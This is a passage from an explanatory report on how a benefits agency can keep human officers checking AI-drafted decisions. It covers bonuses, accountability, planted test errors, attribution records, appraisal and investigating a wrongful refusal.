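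| Group | Accepted the AI's answer without trying | Correct answers | Correct where people usually beat the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 51% | 64.3% | 50% |
| Bonus on every photograph | 13% | 63.2% | 48% |
| Bonus when the AI was unsure | 20% | 65.3% | 57% |

The bonus on every photograph got people to do far more work but made them slightly less accurate. They often chose to work out the answer and then gave the AI's answer anyway. Some must have agreed with it, but others said they had done this for the money. The targeted bonus worked better because it directed effort to the photographs where people could help. A benefits agency could copy it by rewarding checks on the drafts its system gives the lowest confidence scores. However, a draft may still get a high score when the system has failed to load a doctor's letter, and reviewers would then have no bonus for checking it.

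Other bonuses had less effect. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a bonus for accuracy didn't reliably change how often raters were right, with or without AI help, and didn't reduce their over-reliance on the AI. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that money made people rely less on AI advice and answer more accurately, but they still almost never admitted that they didn't know when advice was available. An agency that wants officers to refer cases they can't settle to someone else should therefore make clear that doing so won't count against them.

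The results of these experiments may not apply well to salaried officials. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies of people making decisions with AI and found that 41 mentioned a flat payment and no bonus. Researchers usually did not explain their choice of amount. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker signs of automation bias in studies where experts did a task from their own job. The paper suggests that many participants in other studies had no reason to check properly.

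People respond to what a reward measures, even if that isn't quite what the employer wanted. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, had 200 people write short stories and 400 write product pitches, half of them with an AI assistant. Among those with the assistant, people rewarded for originality kept using it but copied less of its text than people rewarded for quality. Their writing was technically a little weaker but more varied, though the difference in variety was clear only in the larger trial.

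An agency that rewarded changes to drafts would presumably get more changes. At 67 units per wrong draft rejected, an officer could reject all 1,000 drafts unread and collect 3,350 units for the 50 that were wrong. To remove the profit, the agency would have to deduct just over 3.5 units for each correct draft she rejected. It would also need someone to recheck her rejections. If she is overriding drafts for the bonus, the share of her changes that were right (75% for Reviewer A) will fall.

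A reward for catches can also discourage officers from reporting a fault that produces the same error every week, because they would lose reward money once it was fixed. The agency would notice if they kept correcting the same error without reporting it.

The alternative is to pay for each check, whatever it finds. This costs the same 2 units per check and means the bonus no longer depends on luck, but the agency has to know that the check took place, and a log can record that an officer opened a file without showing whether she read it. Ordinary pay with enough time for proper checks, plus praise for good catches, seems better than either kind of bonus. Officers have less to game, though the agency still needs some way to tell who is checking.

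### Judging the process or the outcome

An officer can be held accountable for how she reached a decision (*process accountability*) or for whether it was right (*outcome accountability*). *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reports that process accountability mostly worked better in laboratory experiments, including many that Lerner and Tetlock reviewed in 1999. People who had to justify their process searched for information more thoroughly, judged probabilities better and were less likely to persist with a failing course because of what they had already spent on it. Pressure over outcomes may make people too anxious to think flexibly, and it gives them no guidance on how to do better.

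Process accountability is also fairer to the officer who refused the warehouse worker. She followed a good process, and the outcome was bad because of a letter she couldn't have seen.

However, Patil and colleagues point out that most of these experiments used an unusual kind of process accountability, in which participants didn't know what their evaluators regarded as a good process, so they had to prepare for any reasonable objection. Officers with a checklist know what their manager wants, and can tick every box without thinking about the claimant. Outcome accountability also did better in one study when the task required judging a case as a whole instead of analysing its parts. Some benefit claims require this kind of judgment, such as those that depend on whether a worker had good reason to quit.

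Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, describe how each kind of accountability fails among intelligence analysts, whose forecasts are also hard to score. Process accountability can become a ritual in which people put their effort into looking rigorous. Outcome accountability tempts people to manipulate the score. When the food company H. J. Heinz gave managers bonuses only if earnings rose each year, the managers changed the timing of shipments and paid for services they hadn't yet received. A benefits officer could improve her score by picking the easy claims from the queue. The agency can prevent this by assigning claims at random, or detect it by comparing the kinds of claims each officer handles.

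Heavy blame for bad outcomes can also lead reviewers to reject drafts without reading them. Suppose that deciding a claim afresh takes an officer half an hour longer than approving the draft, and that one draft in 20 is wrong. If a wrong approval would cause her more than ten hours' worth of trouble, and a rejection would cause her none, she is better off rejecting every draft unread. This defensive rejection can look like care at first. The signs of it are that she rejects more drafts, a smaller share of her rejections change the result, and claimants wait longer.

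Managers also see only some of the outcomes. Gersen and Stephenson argue in *Over-Accountability* that even a rational overseer who lacks information will sometimes reward bad actions, and that stronger accountability then makes things worse. If an agency investigates every overpayment but hears about a wrongful refusal only when somebody appeals, its officers will learn that refusing is safer. An audit that samples grants and refusals separately would show how often each is wrong.

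*Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* reviews 266 experiments, but most work of this kind has studied students in laboratories, not people in offices. An experiment described by Accountable Governance, a research project at Utrecht University, is closer to office work because it included professional regulators, who had to make a judgement from incomplete and conflicting information. Accountability improved their decision time and their recall of the facts, and stopped them from giving too much weight to whatever they had read last.

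A manager can get closer to the process accountability that worked in the experiments by choosing a few of the officer's decisions at random and asking her to explain them. She won't know which decisions will come up or what the manager will ask, so a checklist won't prepare her. The manager's tone may matter too. Patil and colleagues contrast asking people to explain how they reached a conclusion with telling them they "will be required to explain" it, and cite research showing that people react badly to controls that treat them as lazy or incompetent.

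Process is therefore the better standard for judging a single decision. Over hundreds of decisions, luck matters less, so an agency should use the outcomes to test whether the process it requires works.

### Asking for the officer's view before or after the draft

The software could hide the draft until the officer has recorded her own decision. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports, in a summary of earlier research, that asking people to decide before they see an AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance.

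It would also show where to look for errors. Suppose she is right about 90% of claims on her own, the system is right about 95%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They would disagree on 140 of 1,000 claims, including 45 of the 50 that the system got wrong. In practice their mistakes will overlap, because both work from the same file.

Deciding 1,000 claims from the beginning would take too much time, and the agency bought the system to avoid that work. If she decides only 50 claims a month this way, at 25 minutes each instead of 15 for an ordinary check, she needs a little over eight extra hours. In that time she could have made 33 ordinary checks, which would have caught about one error. But she keeps practising the judgement her job depends on, and the agency learns how well she decides without a draft.

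Asking for a reviewer's view after she has seen the draft takes less effort, but makes it easier for her to fake one. In 2023, Arous, Kennard and colleagues interviewed 27 area chairs, the senior researchers who weigh up a paper's reviews and guide the decision on it (*Hands-Off or Hands-On?*, 2026). Twelve thought an automatic summary of the reviews would be useful, but many worried that it would make chairs lazy. Participants asked for software that would make them edit the summary rather than paste it unchanged, and one wanted chairs to be "an active component of the loop".

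Reviewers want this, which is encouraging, but the interviews didn't test whether it works. If the software requires an edit, an officer can change "however" to "but" and sign. This would be visible in the log, because her edits would never change a fact or a figure.

A better requirement would be for the officer to type the fact that decides the case and the page where she found it. She should have to do this when approving a draft, not when rejecting it, since people in *Bias in the Loop* missed more errors when rejecting a figure took more work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that automation bias seems to vary with the interface, the task and accountability. Officers may still come to type the same phrase every time, but a manager can search for repeated phrases and check whether the cited pages contain the facts.

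### Naming one reviewer or two

Two officers who check independently should catch more errors than one. If each catches 60% of errors, together they catch 84%, because the second catches 60% of what the first missed. But the second check is worth less than the first, because when 5% of drafts are wrong, the first catches an average of 3 errors per 100 drafts and the second only 1.2 more.

Suppose two officers have time for 600 checks each and share a queue of 1,200 drafts, 60 of them wrong. If they divide the queue, they catch 36 errors. If they both check the same 600 drafts, they catch about 25 and leave the other 600 unread. An agency should therefore check every draft once before checking any draft twice, except where a mistake would do unusual harm. The risk of such harm is presumably why Judge Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft.

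Two signatures can even be worse than one. If each officer relies on the other and catches only 30% of errors, together they catch 51%, which is worse than one officer who would catch more than that alone. Some of the area chairs Arous and colleagues interviewed usually deferred to the reviewers' consensus, and five worried about whether it was appropriate to overrule the reviewers. Deferring may be right when several experts have read a paper closely, but it is riskier when the first officer has signed without checking.

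The agency can hide the first officer's decision from the second officer. To find out whether the second is relying on the first, the agency can show the first officer's signature on some drafts and hide it on others, then compare how many errors the second catches. Naming one officer per decision is usually better, because everyone then knows who has to explain it. If the agency wants two, it should make one responsible for the facts and the other for the law.

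### Auditing at random or planting errors

A random audit of finished decisions finds real errors, including those that officers introduced. But when few drafts are wrong, it is a poor measure of how well an officer checks them. If 0.5% of drafts are wrong, a sample of 100 has a 61% chance of containing no wrong drafts.

Planting errors is a much faster test. An officer who catches 60% of errors would miss all of five planted ones only about 1% of the time, so five are enough to distinguish her from a colleague who signs everything. But even 20 planted errors in a month can't rank careful officers, because she would usually catch anywhere from 8 to 16 of them by chance.

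Checking twenty planted drafts at 15 minutes each takes five hours that she could have spent on real claimants. With the better system, the real checks she gave up would have caught only 0.06 errors on average. Writing convincing drafts takes more work. The agency could start from closed cases in which it knows the right answer, change the names, and alter one fact or remove one document.

The agency must also make sure that an approved planted draft never takes effect. If a planted refusal reached a real claimant, the agency would have wronged that person on purpose. The software should therefore intercept every planted draft, whatever the officer decides.

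Planting errors deceives the officer about particular drafts, but the agency can still be open about the practice, just as a shop can tell its staff that it uses mystery shoppers without saying when they will come. The agency should tell officers beforehand that it plants errors, roughly how many, and how it will use the results. It should identify each planted error soon after the officer decides, so that she can learn from it and doesn't come to think the system is five times worse than it is. Secret tests that led straight to discipline would give her good reason to distrust her managers.

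Planted errors measure only whether an officer catches the kinds of mistake somebody thought to plant. Officers may also learn to recognise the fakes, perhaps because the claim numbers look odd. If they catch 90% of the planted errors but a random audit finds that they miss half of the real ones, the planted errors are too easy to spot or too obviously fake. An agency needs random audits as well as planted errors, because it can't make that comparison without an audit.

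### Recording who did what

A careful officer also needs a way to show what she contributed. IBM's AI Attribution Toolkit borrows its approach from scientific papers that state what each author contributed. According to The Next Web's *Bosses want you to use AI. Then they credit the AI*, users record how much a chatbot generated and what a person checked, and the toolkit turns their answers into a statement. For the school cleaner's claim, such a statement might read: "AI drafted the decision. The officer compared the wage slips with the draft, found earnings from the wrong quarter, recalculated them and changed the refusal to a grant."

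This detail matters because saying only that AI was involved can make things worse. The Next Web quotes Christoph Riedl, a Northeastern University professor, who says managers who learn only that someone used AI tend to assume the AI led the work. He advises people to say exactly what they did.

Cruder records are easy to game. When some companies counted tokens, the units of text that an AI model processes, staff sent chatbots pointless questions to raise their totals. Requiring staff to credit AI has also failed. An engineering executive at Adidas said that his engineers stopped using AI because they didn't want a footnote crediting it for part of their best work. Crediting the result without mentioning AI worked better there.

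Benefits officers can't stop using the system, so they might instead rewrite correct drafts to make them look like their own. They could also fill in the record by habit. If an officer writes "read the full file" on a planted draft that the file plainly contradicts, or 40 seconds after opening a 60-page file, her statement isn't evidence that she read the file. The software should record opening times and changes automatically, so that she writes only what it can't record, such as why she telephoned a claimant.

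### Appraising the benefits officer

Suppose the officer's manager appraises her after six months. She has received 6,000 drafts, including ten planted errors a month.

1. Work out what she had time for. She had 150 hours a month and a proper check takes 15 minutes, so she could have checked 3,600 drafts.
2. See which files she opened and how she chose them. The log shows 3,540, mostly refusals and claims with several employers. She had told her manager that she couldn't check the rest.
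3. Count the planted errors she caught in the files she opened. She opened 36 of the 60 and caught 22, or 61%. With so few, her true rate could easily be anywhere from 45% to 77%, so the manager shouldn't rank her below a colleague who caught 25.
4. Have an auditor re-examine some of her changes and a random sample of her approvals, without knowing whose they are. Of 40 changes, 30 corrected an error and 10 introduced one. Seven of those 10 misread the same rule on part-time earnings, so she needs training on that rule.
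5. Look for useful work that the counts leave out. She reported that the system kept using the wrong quarter for school staff, and the developer repaired the fault. This will have reduced her later catches, and she deserves credit for it.
6. Ask her to explain three decisions chosen at random, including one in which she approved the draft. She should be able to point to the evidence in the file.
7. Decide separately about praise, pay and workload. She has checked about as much as her hours allowed and deserves a good appraisal. The 2,460 drafts she left unopened are a reason to change the quota.

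### Investigating the warehouse worker's refusal

This order of steps puts the claimant first and limits the effect of hindsight on the investigator.

1. Put things right for the claimant. The agency pays the worker what it owes him, apologises and gives him the name of someone who will explain what happened.
2. Preserve the record before anyone can tidy it up. The investigator saves the draft, the version of the software, the officer's log and the file exactly as she saw it.
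3. Trace where the mistake entered. The doctor's letter reached the agency and its scanner copied it properly, but the developer's software failed to load it.
4. Test what a careful officer would have seen. The investigator mixes the file in with nine others and gives them to three officers who don't know the result. If none of them asks about a missing letter, it would be unfair to say that she should have.
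5. Check her time, her authority and her duties. The log shows that she read both statements, and she could have rejected the draft. She had no instruction to telephone claimants when a file looked complete.
6. Ask the same questions about everyone else. The investigator finds two earlier appeals in which a letter had gone missing. The agency's manager had seen both and told neither the officers nor the developer.
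7. Write a separate finding for each party, naming something that each did or failed to do. The officer isn't at fault. The manager is at fault for keeping quiet about the earlier cases. The developer is at fault for selling software that gives no warning when a document fails to load.
8. Look for other people with the same problem. The agency searches its scanner's records for documents that never reached a claim file, reopens those claims, and adds a few files with missing letters to its planted errors.
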